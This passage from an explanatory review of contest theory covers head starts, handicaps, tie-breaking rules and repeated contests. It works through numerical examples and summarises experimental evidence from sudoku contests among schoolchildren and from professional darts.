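| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 20 | 40% | 8 | 92 |
| 60 | 40 | 30% | 12 | 88 |
| 50 | 50 | 25% | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| 30 | 70 | 15% | 10.5 | 89.5 |
| 10 | 90 | 5% | 4.5 | 95.5 |

The worst opponent for the favourite is one who values the prize half as much. A strong opponent wins often but values the prize almost as highly as the favourite does, and a very weak one hardly ever wins. Franke and colleagues turn this into a rule for a designer who wants exactly two active contestants. The favourite should face the second strongest contestant if the favourite's value is less than the sum of the second strongest's and the weakest's, and otherwise the weakest. With values of 100, 80 and 60, the sum is 140, so the bonus should go to the contestant with 80. With values of 100,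 50 and 30, the sum is 80, so it should go to the one with 30.

Franke and colleagues prove, however, that when the rule selects the second strongest contestant and the three values all differ, the designer can get more total effort by drawing in the third. With values of 100, 80 and 60, a bonus of 20 for the middle contestant yields a total of 92. If the designer also gives the weakest contestant a bonus of 39, the favourite has to clear 39 instead of 20, and its average effort rises from 60 to 63.6. The middle contestant then finds it worthwhile to compete only for scores above about 51, so it stays out half the time instead of a fifth of the time, and its average effort falls from 32 to 27.3. The weakest adds 1.3, which brings the total to 92.3.

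The extra effort again comes from a change in who wins. The middle contestant's chance falls from 40 to 34 per cent. Most of the loss goes to the favourite, which values the prize more, and only 2 percentage points go to the weakest. A gain of 0.3 would hardly justify a more complicated rule in practice. It matters more for the theory, because it means a designer can't find the best head starts by considering only pairs of contestants. With handicaps, by contrast, two active contestants are always enough to maximise effort in an all-pay auction.

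No general solution exists for three or more contestants, because the equilibria are hard to find. Siegel (2014), in *Asymmetric Contests with Head Starts and Nonmonotonic Costs*, gives an algorithm that constructs the equilibrium for a large class of contests. It first uses the reaches described above to calculate each contestant's expected payoff, then works upwards from the lowest scores. At each score, it identifies the contestants who could earn exactly their expected payoff by bidding slightly more, and sets the probabilities of bids so that none of them could earn more. It stops when the probabilities of one contestant's bids add up to one.

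The algorithm handles one more active contestant than there are prizes, so with a single prize it covers only two contestants. Franke and colleagues had to construct their three-person equilibrium by hand. Fu and Wu (2021) wrote in *On the Optimal Design of All-Pay Auctions* that a complete account of such contests was still missing.

More prizes allow more patterns of competition. Siegel's working version describes three contestants who value each of two prizes equally but have different head starts. If the largest head start is far enough above the others, the competition splits into a minor and a major league. Sometimes the two weaker contestants compete for one prize at low scores, which the strongest already beats with the head start alone (the minor league), and sometimes all three compete at high scores (the major league). If the two larger head starts are close together, the minor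 league disappears. Two prizes allow these two patterns, three prizes allow five and four allow 14.

### When contestants keep their values private

A designer must know the gap between contestants to match a bonus to it. *On optimal head starts in all-pay auctions* (Seel and Wasser, 2014) studies two contestants who each know how much they value the prize but not how much the other does. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 (the paper uses a scale from 0 to 1). Neither contestant is an underdog in advance, so giving one a head start is favouritism.

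Without a head start, a contestant's effort is the square of the value it places on the prize, divided by 200. Its effort is 12.5 if it values the prize at 50, and 50 if it values the prize at 100. Total effort averages 33.3, and the higher of the two efforts averages 25.

If one contestant now gets a bonus of 16, the other has to bid more than 16 to have any chance of winning, which is worthwhile only if it values the prize at 40 or more. At a value of 40, a bid just above 16 wins whenever the recipient spends nothing. This happens 40 per cent of the time, so the expected winnings are 40 per cent of 40, or 16, about equal to the bid. In equilibrium, neither contestant makes any effort if its value is below 40. Above 40, the contestant without the bonus spends 8 more than it would if there were no bonus, and the recipient spends 8 less.

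Those changes of 8 cancel out on average, because both contestants are equally likely to have high values. Total effort still falls from 33.3 to 31.2, because low-value contestants stop making the effort they used to make. But the higher of the two efforts rises on average, from 25 to 25.3, because low-value contestants rarely made the higher effort and a high-value contestant facing the bonus now tries harder.

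A bonus of about 16 is best for a designer who cares only about the highest effort, and it raises that effort by little more than 1 per cent. For anyone who also cares about average effort, Seel and Wasser prove that a sufficiently small bonus is worse than none. This is because a bonus of 1 is enough to drive out everyone with a value below 10, and a bonus of 4 drives out everyone below 20, while the extra push on high-value contestants is only half the bonus.

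A larger bonus can still help if the designer gives the highest effort a weight above about 0.63 and the average effort the rest. At that weight, the best bonus jumps from zero to about 4. Seel and Wasser show that a head start lowers total effort for a wide class of distributions, but they derive the results about the highest effort only for evenly spread values.

It would be easy to blame private information for the contrast with the contest between 100 and 50. Giving the same bonus of 16 in three different contests suggests otherwise:

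| Contest | Total effort, no bonus | Total effort, bonus of 16 | Higher effort, no bonus | Higher effort, bonus of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known values of 100 and 50, bonus to the underdog | 37.5 | 53.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |
| Known values of 100 and 100 | 100 | 84 | 66.7 | 59.6 |
| Private values between 0 and 100 | 33.3 | 31.2 | 25 | 25.3 |

When both contestants value the prize at 100 and know it, the bonus lowers total effort by its full amount. The recipient's average effort falls from 50 to 35.3, and its rival's falls from 50 to 48.7. Siegel also finds that, for any number of prizes, contestants with larger head starts win more often and spend less than others who value the prizes equally. A head start lowers total effort in both contests between equals, whether or not they know each other's values. It raises total effort when the contestants' values are 100 and 50 because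 the favourite then has a surplus of 50 that the designer can extract.

Private information explains the small rise in the highest effort. When values are private, the contestants who stay out are those who value the prize least, whereas with known equal values, the rival who stays out values it at 100 and might have made a large bid. If one contestant is more likely than the other to have a high value, a head start for the weaker one again works against an advantage. Kirkegaard (2009), in *Favoritism in Asymmetric Contests*, finds that it then raises total effort even though the values are private.

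## What does a designer gain by combining the two tools?

In an all-pay auction, a designer who combines a head start with a handicap can raise total effort to the full value the favourite places on the prize. In a lottery contest, adding a head start to the best handicap gains nothing. For contestants who value the prize at 100 and 50, the most total effort a designer can get is:

| Tools used | All-pay auction | Lottery contest |
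| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.5 | 33.3 |
| Handicap only | 75 | 37.5 |
| Head start only | 87.5 | 33.3 |
| Both | 100 | 37.5 |

Franke and colleagues prove that this ranking of the tools holds for any number of contestants, provided that the two strongest value the prize differently. If those two value it equally, an all-pay auction already extracts the prize's full value without any favouritism. Franke and colleagues also prove that a designer who can use at least one tool always gets more from the all-pay auction than from the lottery contest.

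### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

A contestant can always make no effort and lose nothing, so its average effort never exceeds the prize's value to it times its chance of winning. Total effort therefore cannot exceed 100, the prize's value to the favourite, and it reaches 100 only if the favourite always wins and its effort equals that full value.

A head start alone can't make the favourite spend 100. The underdog would need a bonus of about 100, but any bonus above 50 lets it outscore the favourite at a profit. The designer can prevent this by also handicapping the underdog. Suppose the underdog gets 100 free points, its own effort adds nothing to its score, and the favourite wins ties. The favourite can then either spend exactly 100 to win the prize or give it up.

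Franke and colleagues compare the result to the end of a pole vault competition, when one athlete is left jumping against the bar. A minimum effort of 100 for everyone would have much the same effect, but if nobody met it, nobody would get the prize. Kirkegaard points out that the threat to withhold the prize isn't credible in contests that must produce a winner.

The designer can bring total effort close to 100 without changing the rule for ties. Franke and colleagues describe a family of combinations of the two tools. In this example, the underdog's bonus is 100 minus 50 times the weight on its effort. The underdog can then always reach a score of 100 by spending 50, so neither side expects a profit. As the weight falls, the favourite wins more often and total effort rises. The last column of the table shows what happens if the designer sets the rules for a favourite with a value of 100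 when its value is really 90.

| Weight on underdog's effort | Underdog's bonus | Favourite's average effort | Underdog's average effort | Favourite's chance of winning | Total effort | Total if favourite's value is 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 75 | 63 |
| 1 | 50 | 75 | 12.5 | 75% | 87.5 | 64.9 |
| 0.4 | 80 | 90 | 5 | 90% | 95 | 43.9 |
| 0 | 100 (favourite wins ties) | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100 | 0 |

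The first two rows show the best handicap and the best head start, each used alone. The rule that produces the most effort in theory is also the most fragile. A favourite who values the prize at 90 will refuse to put in 100 units of effort, and the underdog will win with its free points. Even if the designer knows the favourite's value exactly, the favourite gains nothing by competing and might as well stay out. Fu and Wu note that it is also an equilibrium for nobody to make any effort.

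Their 2021 paper on all-pay auctions extends the result to designers who care about more than total effort. The designer first uses handicaps to set each contestant's chance of winning, then gives the same head start to everyone except the contestant most likely to win. The head start takes away that likely winner's remaining profit without changing the odds. The designer can set any combination of chances this way, and each contestant spends the prize's value to it times its chance of winning.

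A designer who wants even odds between two contestants with values of 100 and 50 therefore gets 75, but evening the odds with a head start alone yields 54. For three contestants with values of 100, 50 and 50 and chances of winning of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, the all-pay auction yields 70 and the lottery contest yields 45. A contest with three or more contestants can have many equilibria, and Fu and Wu assume that the contestants play the one the designer likes best.

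### Why the lottery contest gains nothing

In the lottery contest, a head start replaces its holder's effort one for one, so total effort falls as the underdog's head start grows. At a head start of 11.1, the underdog makes no effort, and total effort has fallen from 33.3 to 22.2.

Beyond that point, a larger head start at first makes the favourite try harder, because the underdog has no effort left to withdraw. The favourite's effort rises to 25 when the head start reaches 25, then falls. Head starts can extract at most a quarter of the favourite's value this way, so they help only if the contestants' total effort would otherwise be lower.

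With two contestants, head starts raise total effort only if the favourite values the prize more than three times as much as the underdog. With more contestants, a ratio above three is still necessary but may not be enough. If the favourite values the prize at 100 and faces one rival who values it at 30, head starts raise total effort from 23.1 to 25. If it faces three such rivals, total effort is already 27.3, and head starts can't raise it. A ratio of four is always enough, because total effort without favouritism never exceeds the second-highest value.

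Even when a head start raises total effort, a handicap raises it more. If the favourite values the prize at 100 and the underdog values it at 20, the best head start gives the underdog 25 points, and only the favourite makes an effort, spending 25. If the designer instead multiplies the underdog's effort by five, the underdog spends 5 to score the same 25 points. The favourite faces the same competition and still spends 25, so total effort is 30 instead of 25.

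Franke and colleagues use this substitution to prove that no combination beats the best handicap. When the head start is removed, contestants who were already exerting effort replace the lost bonus with more effort. For those who weren't, the designer can choose a weight at which they will work to earn the points they used to get free. Every contestant's score stays the same, but it now comes entirely from effort.

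The best lottery contest brings in weaker contestants, whereas the best all-pay auction leaves only the favourite competing.

### Handicaps when values are private

To make the take-it-or-leave-it offer, the designer must know what the prize is worth to the favourite. When values are private, the underdog is the contestant more likely to place a low value on the prize. Kirkegaard proves that a small head start for the underdog raises total effort whatever handicap is already in place, while a handicap on the favourite may raise or lower it.

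Suppose the underdog's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50, and the favourite's anywhere between 0 and 100. Kirkegaard uses a result from the economist Roger Myerson, who showed that average total effort equals the average "virtual value" of the winner. This is the winner's value minus an allowance for the profit that contestants keep because they have private information. In this example, it is twice the value minus 50 for the underdog, and twice the value minus 100 for the favourite. To maximise total effort, the underdog should win whenever its value is no more than 25 below the favourite's.

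An all-pay auction without favouritism gets this wrong in both directions:

- A favourite with a value of 25 beats every underdog with a lower value, although it should always lose.
- A favourite with a value of 81 loses to an underdog with a value above 45, although it should always win.

A head start corrects the first error but not the second. The best head start is a bonus of about 26, which keeps the favourite out when its value is below 41 but doesn't change who wins when both compete. A handicap on the favourite makes the underdog win more often at all values, so it reduces the first error but worsens the second.

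| Range of private values | No favouritism | Best handicap | Best head start | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underdog 0 to 50, favourite 0 to 100 | 21.7 | 25.1 | 26.0 | 26.1 |
| Underdog 0 to 20, favourite 0 to 100 | 10.0 | 20.3 | 24.6 | 25.0 |

A designer who can only use handicaps should handicap the favourite in both rows. A designer who can also use head starts should still handicap the favourite in the first row, but should handicap the underdog in the second. There, the designer does best by giving the underdog 50 free points and ignoring its effort. The favourite then exerts 50 units of effort whenever its value is above 50, which is half the time, so total effort averages 25, more than the underdog would ever be willing to exert.

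Kirkegaard finds that the handicap has already switched to the underdog when the favourite's highest possible value is three times the underdog's. Once the head start has dealt with the low values, the designer can use the handicap to stop the underdog winning too often at high ones. In both rows, however, adding the second tool gains little, and most of the benefit comes from the head start.

Sometimes the designer should handicap the underdog even without a head start. Suppose the underdog is like the favourite half the time and has no interest in the prize the other half. An interested underdog knows it faces a serious rival, while the favourite knows its rival may not compete, so the underdog tries harder than a favourite that values the prize equally. Counting only half of the underdog's effort corrects this exactly. The handicap raises total effort and ensures that the prize goes to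 whoever values it more.

Kirkegaard's practical example is a Canadian research programme that combines the two tools. The funding agency based 60 per cent of an established scholar's score on past achievements and 40 per cent on the proposed research. For a new scholar, it could reverse the weights if that gave a better score. Giving established scholars both a head start and a handicap could produce better proposals if new scholars value a grant much more than established scholars do, which would make the established scholar the underdog. In the published version of the paper, Kirkegaard adds that favouritism can sometimes raise effort and leave both contestants better off on average.

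### Ties as hidden favouritism

A tie-breaking rule can favour one side without adding points or changing weights. Until 2016, weightlifting competitions awarded ties to the lighter athlete, and a boxing champion usually keeps the title after a draw. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (Goel and Goyal, 2023) studies two-person contests in which ties become more likely as the contestants' efforts get closer, and finds that total effort is highest when the weaker contestant wins every tie.

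Suppose a contestant wins outright with a probability equal to its own effort divided by the sum of its own effort and twice its rival's. Otherwise the contest is a tie. If the underdog wins all ties, the favourite's chance of winning is F / (F + 2U), where F is the favourite's effort and U is the underdog's. This is the lottery contest with a weight of 2 on the underdog's effort. If the favourite values the prize at 100 and the underdog values it at 50, the tie-breaking rule therefore has the same effect as the best handicap, and total effort is 37.5. Total effort is 30.8 if a coin toss decides ties and 24 if the favourite wins them.

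In another of their models, a tie-breaking rule acts as a hidden head start. Each contestant's chance of winning outright is its effort divided by one more than total effort. The remaining probability is that of a tie, so winning ties is equivalent to having one extra unit of effort. As with any head start in a lottery contest, the recipient cuts its own effort by the same amount, so total effort is 32.3 whoever wins ties.

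Goel and Goyal also show that if effort has diminishing returns in this second model, tossing a coin before a contest between equals produces more effort than waiting for a tie. The gain is only about half a per cent when the chance of winning depends on the square root of effort and both contestants value the prize at 100.

In all-pay auctions, a cap on spending makes ties more likely because both sides can stop at the cap. *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions* (Szech, 2015) finds that the designer should combine a looser cap with a rule that slightly favours the weaker contestant in a tie. The take-it-or-leave-it offer needs a tie-break that favours the stronger contestant, because that contestant spends just enough to draw level.

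### The cost of treating everyone alike

A designer may have to use neutral rules, which treat all contestants alike. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) calculates how much effort the designer loses under such rules when two contestants fight several battles at once. For example, two firms might compete on several features of a new technology, with the prize depending on how many comparisons each one wins. A neutral rule gives both firms the same reward for the same number of wins. Without that restriction, the designer can credit the weaker firm with some wins in advance.

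A reward motivates a contestant most when the contestant is likely to be exactly one win short of it. Suppose there are seven battles and the favourite has a 70 per cent chance of winning each. Its most likely number of wins in any six battles is four, so the reward works best at the fifth win. The best unrestricted rule gives the prize to the favourite if it wins at least five battles and to the underdog otherwise.

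The best neutral rule also requires five wins for the whole prize, but it must set that requirement for both sides, and it splits the prize if neither reaches five. Half of the favourite's reward now depends on its third win, which is rarely in doubt. Total effort is 59 per cent of what the unrestricted rule would produce, or 72 per cent if the favourite's chance in each battle is 65 per cent. If that chance is 55 per cent, a simple majority is best with or without the neutrality restriction, so neutrality does not reduce effort.

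Fan and colleagues show that the proportional loss never shrinks as the contestants become more unequal, and approaches one half in extreme cases. With an odd number of battles, the loss is zero as long as the weaker contestant's costs are no more than about 7.4 times the stronger one's. With an even number, any difference in costs causes some loss.

These reassuring figures apply only when luck largely decides each battle. With seven battles, the results hold only if the Tullock power is at most one seventh, and the underdog's costs must then be about 377 times the favourite's to give the favourite a 70 per cent chance in each battle. Neutrality can lose the designer much more in a single decisive contest. With values of 100 and 50, an all-pay auction yields 100 with favouritism but 37.5 without it. Making the neutral contest less decisive raises the yield only to 41.6, unless the designer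 can also impose a minimum effort.

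## Should a repeated contest favour past winners or past losers?

When two contestants of similar strength meet twice, a designer who wants the most total effort should usually favour the first-round winner in the second round. If one contestant is much stronger, the designer should favour the loser instead. Favouring the winner makes the first round more valuable to win but unbalances the second. Favouring the loser reduces the value of winning the first round, and it balances the second only if the loser is the weaker contestant. The designer has to announce either rule before the first round and keep to it afterwards, even if a different rule then looks better.

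### Two rounds between equals

Suppose two identical contestants compete in two lottery contests, each with a prize of 100. The designer announces at the start that the first-round winner's effort will count several times over in the second round.

The contestants can work out the second round first. The early winner wins that round with probability p, which equals the weight divided by one plus the weight. As in any lottery contest, each contestant's effort equals the prize times its own chance of winning times its rival's chance. The early winner therefore expects a payoff of 100p − 100p(1 − p), or 100p², and the early loser expects 100(1 − p)². The difference is 100(2p − 1).

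In the first round, the contestants compete for the prize of 100 and for this difference, which together come to 200p. Two equals in a lottery contest spend half of what is at stake between them, so

first-round effort = 100p, and second-round effort = 200p(1 − p).

| Weight on the early winner's effort | Early winner's chance in round two | Effort in round one | Effort in round two | Total effort |
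| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 (favours the loser) | 25% | 25 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1 (no bias) | 50% | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 60 | 48 | 108 |
| 3 | 75% | 75 | 37.5 | 112.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 90 | 18 | 108 |

Total effort is highest when the first-round winner's effort gets a weight of 3 in the second round. Each contestant's effort is then 37.5 in the first round and 18.75 in the second, compared with 25 in each round without the bias. Favouring the loser by the same factor makes the second round just as uneven and also gives both contestants a reason not to win the first.

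The early winner should get at least a small advantage, because a small bias raises first-round effort by much more than it lowers second-round effort. If the early winner's chance rises from 50 to 51 per cent, first-round effort rises by 1 and second-round effort falls by only 0.02. The reward for winning the first round grows in proportion to the bias, whereas second-round effort barely changes near even odds. A bias ten times as large raises first-round effort by ten times as much but lowers second-round effort by a hundred times as much, so the designer should limit the bias.

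*Biased Contests and Moral Hazard* (Meyer, 1992) models two identical employees who dislike risk and whose effort the employer can't observe. It argues for giving the early winner a bonus in the later contest, which is a head start rather than a handicap. Because the employees are identical, only luck separates the early winner from the early loser. The employer still gains by letting that luck affect their later careers, since both work harder at the start to win the head start.

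The designer can do better still by moving all the prize money to the second round. If the prize is 200 and the weight stays at 3, the contestants spend 50 in the first round, where they compete only for the advantage, and 75 in the second, for a total of 125. Pham (2023), in *Essays on cost and surplus sharing games and contest theory*, credits Clark and colleagues with the result that the whole prize should be awarded in the final round when contestants are identical. Pham adds that a small first-round prize can be better when they are very unequal.

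In *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, Klein and Schmutzler (2021) ran an experiment to test a related prediction, that one large prize that takes past performance into account produces more effort than a series of small prizes. The large prize did produce more effort, but by less than predicted. One reason was that in the repeated contests, participants who had fallen behind worked harder than leaders who had made the same effort in the first round. Klein and Schmutzler call this a revenge effect.

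### When one contestant is stronger

Meyer assumes that the contestants start with even odds. But if one contestant values each prize at 100 and the other at 50, the favourite wins an unbiased second round two times in three. The first-round winner is probably the favourite, so giving that winner even a small advantage moves the odds further from even and noticeably reduces second-round effort.

In the table below, the designer triples the weight on one contestant's effort in the second round. The designer knows both values but not which contestant has which, so the rule can depend only on who won the first round.

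| Prize values | Who gets triple weight | Effort in round one | Effort in round two | Total effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 and 100 | Nobody | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 and 100 | Early winner | 75 | 37.5 | 112.5 |
| 100 and 100 | Early loser | 25 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 100 and 50 | Nobody | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 100 and 50 | Early winner | 47.0 | 23.6 | 70.6 |
| 100 and 50 | Early loser | 18.6 | 28.3 | 46.9 |
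| 100 and 10 | Nobody | 9.1 | 9.1 | 18.2 |
| 100 and 10 | Early winner | 9.8 | 4.6 | 14.4 |
| 100 and 10 | Early loser | 8.3 | 17.5 | 25.8 |

If the favourite values the prize at 100 and the underdog at 50, favouring the winner still raises total effort, but by only 6 per cent. If the values are 100 and 10, favouring the winner lowers total effort by about a fifth, while favouring the loser raises it by about 40 per cent. A slight bias towards the winner raises total effort in this example only if the favourite values the prize less than about 3.15 times as much as the underdog does.

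The designer also learns more from the first round when the gap is large. With values of 100 and 10, the favourite wins that round almost nine times in ten, so help for the loser usually reaches the underdog. With values of 100 and 50, the help often goes to the favourite instead. Helping the loser then lowers second-round effort from 33.3 to 28.3, although always giving the underdog the same triple weight would raise it to 36.

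Ridlon and Shin (2013), in *Favoring the Winner or Loser in Repeated Contests*, reach the same conclusion for a manager who can judge two employees only by their performance in the first period. The manager gets more total effort by favouring the early loser if the employees' abilities differ enough, and by favouring the early winner if their abilities are similar. The first result could justify tolerating or even favouring poor performers.

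A manager can't always choose how large the advantage is. Pham considers indivisible help, such as a training place, that cuts the recipient's cost of effort by a fixed percentage. For contestants equivalent to those with values of 100 and 50, a 20 per cent cut brings total effort to 72.8 if it goes to the early winner and 67.9 if it goes to the loser. With values of 100 and 10, helping the loser produces more effort, 19.9 compared with 18.6.

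All four totals are higher than with no help, because cutting either contestant's cost of effort raises second-round effort. The comparison excludes the cost of the training. Pham finds that the winner should always get the help if the weaker contestant's costs are less than about 3.7 times the stronger one's. Above that ratio, the loser usually should, unless the cost cut is very small.

### Prizes that make the winner stronger

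Some repeated contests favour past winners even without a rule that does so. For example, a football club can spend its prize money on better players. *Incentives versus competitive balance* (Möller, 2012) studies contests in which early success brings a later advantage. In these contests, a larger first prize makes the first round more attractive and the second more lopsided.

Suppose the designer has 200 in prize money to divide between two rounds, and the contestants start out equal. Every 50 won in the first round adds one to the weight on the winner's effort in the second.

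| First prize | Second prize | Winner's later weight | Effort in round one | Effort in round two | Total effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 150 | 2 | 50 | 66.7 | 116.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 3 | 75 | 37.5 | 112.5 |
| 150 | 50 | 4 | 90 | 16 | 106 |
| 200 | 0 | 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The designer does best with a first prize of 50. It gives the winner a useful advantage and leaves most of the money for a second round, in which the loser still has a one-in-three chance of winning.

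### When an early win can end the contest

In a best-of-three contest, the number of matches depends on who wins the early ones. *Biasing Dynamic Contests Between Ex-Ante Symmetric Players* (Barbieri and Serena, 2022) shows that in such a contest the designer should help the loser of the first match, even if the contestants are identical.

Suppose each match is a lottery contest and the first contestant to win two matches gets 100. If they reach a third match, each spends 25 and expects a payoff of 25. In the second match, the leader therefore has 75 to gain, because winning brings 100 and losing leaves an expected payoff of 25. The other contestant, who gets nothing after a second defeat, has only 25 to gain. The leader behaves like a favourite who values the prize three times as much as the opponent does, so counting the trailing contestant's effort three times gives both an equal chance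 of winning the match.

| Rule for the second match | Match one | Match two | Match three (average) | Total effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bias | 32.8 | 18.8 | 12.5 | 64.1 |
| Loser's effort counts three times | 18.8 | 25 | 25 | 68.8 |

Helping the loser reduces effort in the first match, as Meyer's argument implies, but it also raises the chance of a third match from one in four to one in two. Meyer's employees compete in both rounds whatever happens in the first, so helping the loser can't give her employer an extra match.

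Many sports fix their advantages in advance. In volleyball, for example, which team serves first in a set doesn't depend on who won the previous one. Barbieri and Serena find that a designer with a fixed schedule should favour one contestant in the first match and the other in the second. Doubling the weight on the favoured contestant's effort in each of these matches lowers effort by 0.7 in the first match but raises it by 1.8 in the third, because the contestants are more likely to be level after two matches. This schedule gives one of the two identical contestants a better chance of winning overall, though the designer can toss a coin to decide which.

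A designer who cares about the highest individual effort may also want to treat identical contestants differently. Denter and Sisak (2016), in *Head starts in dynamic tournaments?*, find that when contestants meet over several periods, giving one of them a small head start raises the highest effort without lowering total effort. The repetition matters because, as Knyazev and Moser (2024) point out in *Offsetting Distortion Effects of Head Starts on Incentives in Tullock Contests*, both contestants make the same effort when one has a head start in a single round won by whoever has the higher sum of effort and luck.

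### Finding the abler contestant

An employer deciding whom to promote may care more about choosing the abler employee than about how hard the employees work. Suppose the employer sees who did better in each of two rounds but not by how much. The abler employee scores 5 points more on average, and luck changes the gap between their scores by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The abler employee then wins an unbiased round 69 per cent of the time.

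Without a bias, the second round doesn't help the employer choose. If the same employee wins both rounds, the employer promotes the person it would have promoted after the first. If they win one each, the evidence is evenly balanced and the employer might as well toss a coin. The chance of promoting the abler employee therefore stays at 69 per cent.

Now suppose the early winner gets an 8-point bonus in the second round, and the employer promotes whoever wins that round. An early loser who overcomes the bonus is the more able employee 64 per cent of the time, so a split result is now informative. An early winner who wins again is the more able one 77 per cent of the time. Overall, the employer's chance of choosing correctly rises to 74 per cent.

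*Learning from Coarse Information* (Meyer, 1991) shows that an employer's best bias in the final round favours the leader. In earlier rounds, the employer may sometimes learn more by favouring the early loser.

*Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) proves that the bonus should remain even as the difference in ability shrinks and the first result becomes almost pure luck. A first-round win is then very weak evidence of ability, but so is a close result in the second round, and the best bonus depends on the relative strength of these two pieces of evidence. In the example, if the employees don't know who is more able either, the best bonus stays at about 8 points however small the ability gap becomes.

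The early winner then gets the promotion 79 per cent of the time, although the first round was little better than a coin toss. An employee who is lucky first and unlucky later is about 35 per cent more likely to be promoted than one who is unlucky first and lucky later.

The bias is larger still if the employees know which of them is probably more able. If the favourite wins the first round, the second is lopsided and takes little effort, whereas a loss leads to a close second round that takes much more. The favourite therefore works harder than the underdog in the first round, so a first-round win is better evidence of ability and justifies a larger bonus.

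### Changing the rule after round one

A designer who wants effort has a reason to break the promise after the first round. In the contest between equals with two prizes of 100, keeping the promised weight of 3 produces 37.5 units of effort in the second round, while returning to equal weights would produce 50. If the contestants believed the promise, they have already put in 75 units in the first round, so breaking it would bring the total to 125.

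This works only if the contestants don't anticipate it. If they expect equal weights in the second round, their effort in the first is 50, and total effort is 100 instead of 112.5. The loss is larger when the whole 200 is in the second round, because the contestants then make no effort in the first and the total falls from 125 to 100.

When contestants are unequal, a designer who sets the bias after seeing the first result can get less total effort than one who uses no bias. Suppose two contestants value the prize at 100 and 50. The designer will infer that the first-round winner is probably the favourite and, to get the most effort from the second round, will multiply the loser's effort by about 1.3. Both contestants foresee that a win will bring a handicap, so they hold back in the first round, an effect Pham calls ratcheting. Their combined effort is 29.6 in the first round and 33.8 in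 the second, for a total of 63.4. The total would be 66.7 under a rule that forbids any bias and 70.6 under a binding promise to triple the winner's weight.

The best-of-three contest has the same problem, even though its best rule already helps the loser. After the first match, the designer could get more effort from the remaining matches by multiplying the loser's effort by nine instead of three, because a third match would then be more likely. Contestants who expect this exert only 7.8 in the first match, and total effort falls from 68.8 to 64.1, exactly the same as without any bias.

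An employer who wants to identify the abler employee doesn't face this temptation. In the model by Drugov and colleagues, the employer chooses the bias only after the first round and still favours the first-round winner, because that gives the best chance of choosing correctly. The employees can therefore expect the advantage without a promise, and in this model they would make no effort in the first round if they didn't expect it. When the ability gap is very small and nobody knows who is abler, the bias that is best for identifying the abler employee also produces the most total effort.

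## What happens when real competitors are given handicaps?

Underdogs usually try harder when the rules help them, but favourites respond less predictably. Favourites in professional darts throw about as well as before, while student favourites in a laboratory auction cut their bids by about as much as the underdogs raised theirs. Combined effort therefore tends to rise by less than the models imply, and often by too little to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of this evidence comes from individuals competing for small prizes.

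### The underdog's response

In *The Incentive Effects of Affirmative Action in a Real-Effort Tournament*, Calsamiglia, Franke and Rey-Biel (2010) tested both head starts and handicaps on 336 children aged 10 to 13 from two similar private schools in Barcelona. One school taught sudokus (number puzzles) in maths lessons, so its pupils were the favourites. Each child competed against an anonymous child from the other school, and whoever solved more small sudokus in 30 minutes won a €7 book voucher. Anyone could stop early and spend the remaining time drawing.

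Some underdogs received no help. Others got a head start of 8 or 20 solved puzzles. Others earned a bonus puzzle for every two they solved, which gives their effort a weight of 1.5, or for every one they solved, which gives it a weight of 2.

| Help for the underdog | Underdogs' average puzzles solved | Underdogs' average score with bonus | Favourites' average puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
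| None | 22.9 | 22.9 | 35.6 |
| 8 free puzzles | 22.6 | 30.6 | 38.0 |
| 20 free puzzles | 27.0 | 47.0 | 35.4 |
| One extra for every two | 24.3 | 36.4 | 36.5 |
| One extra for every one | 22.1 | 44.1 | 37.7 |

The children's skill varied so much, from no puzzles solved to more than 70, that most differences between the groups could be due to chance. Calsamiglia and colleagues therefore adjust for each child's practice-round result, school grades, school year and gender. After the adjustment, underdogs solve about 4 more puzzles with help than without it, and the increase is similar for all four kinds of help. The practice round took place before the children heard the rules, which makes it a fair basis for comparison. But the unadjusted increase is only 1.1 puzzles, so most of the estimated effect depends on the adjustment.

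Underdogs given 20 free puzzles solved more, although both the lottery contest and the all-pay auction predict that a bonus so far above the average gap of about 13 puzzles would make them work less. Calsamiglia and colleagues suggest that children who had little experience with sudokus couldn't judge how large the bonus was. A child in a quiet classroom also gives up very little by solving another puzzle, so the underdogs may have had little to gain by working less.

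The same experiment gives little support to the idea that merely knowing about a gap discourages people. Another group competed without help and without knowing that one school had trained its pupils. Neither favourites nor underdogs in that group performed significantly differently from those who knew.

In *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, Brox and Goller (2024) analysed 4,776 professional darts matches from about 150 tournaments between 2010 and 2020. A match consists of rounds called legs, and the first player to score exactly 501 points wins the leg. Players take turns throwing three darts, so whoever starts a leg always gets at least as many darts as the opponent. They alternate who starts, but the maximum number of legs is odd, so the player who starts the first leg also starts the last one if every leg is played.

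Brox and Goller measure performance by each player's average score per three darts over the first nine darts of a leg. At that stage the players try to score as many points as possible, and neither can interfere with the other. Favourites average 102.3 and underdogs 97.6. Starting the match raises the underdog's average by 0.69 points. This is small, but Michael van Gerwen improved by only about 0.5 points a year while rising from an average professional to one of the best in the world.

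The table shows how the effects of letting the underdog go first vary with the gap in ability. Asterisks mark changes that are not statistically significant.

| Matches | Favourite's chance of winning | Underdog's average score | Favourite's average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | −7.5 percentage points | +0.69 | −0.23* |
| Most even third | −8.2 | +0.45* | −0.10* |
| Middle third | −10.0 | +0.79 | −0.39* |
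| Most lopsided third | −4.5 | +0.84 | −0.21* |

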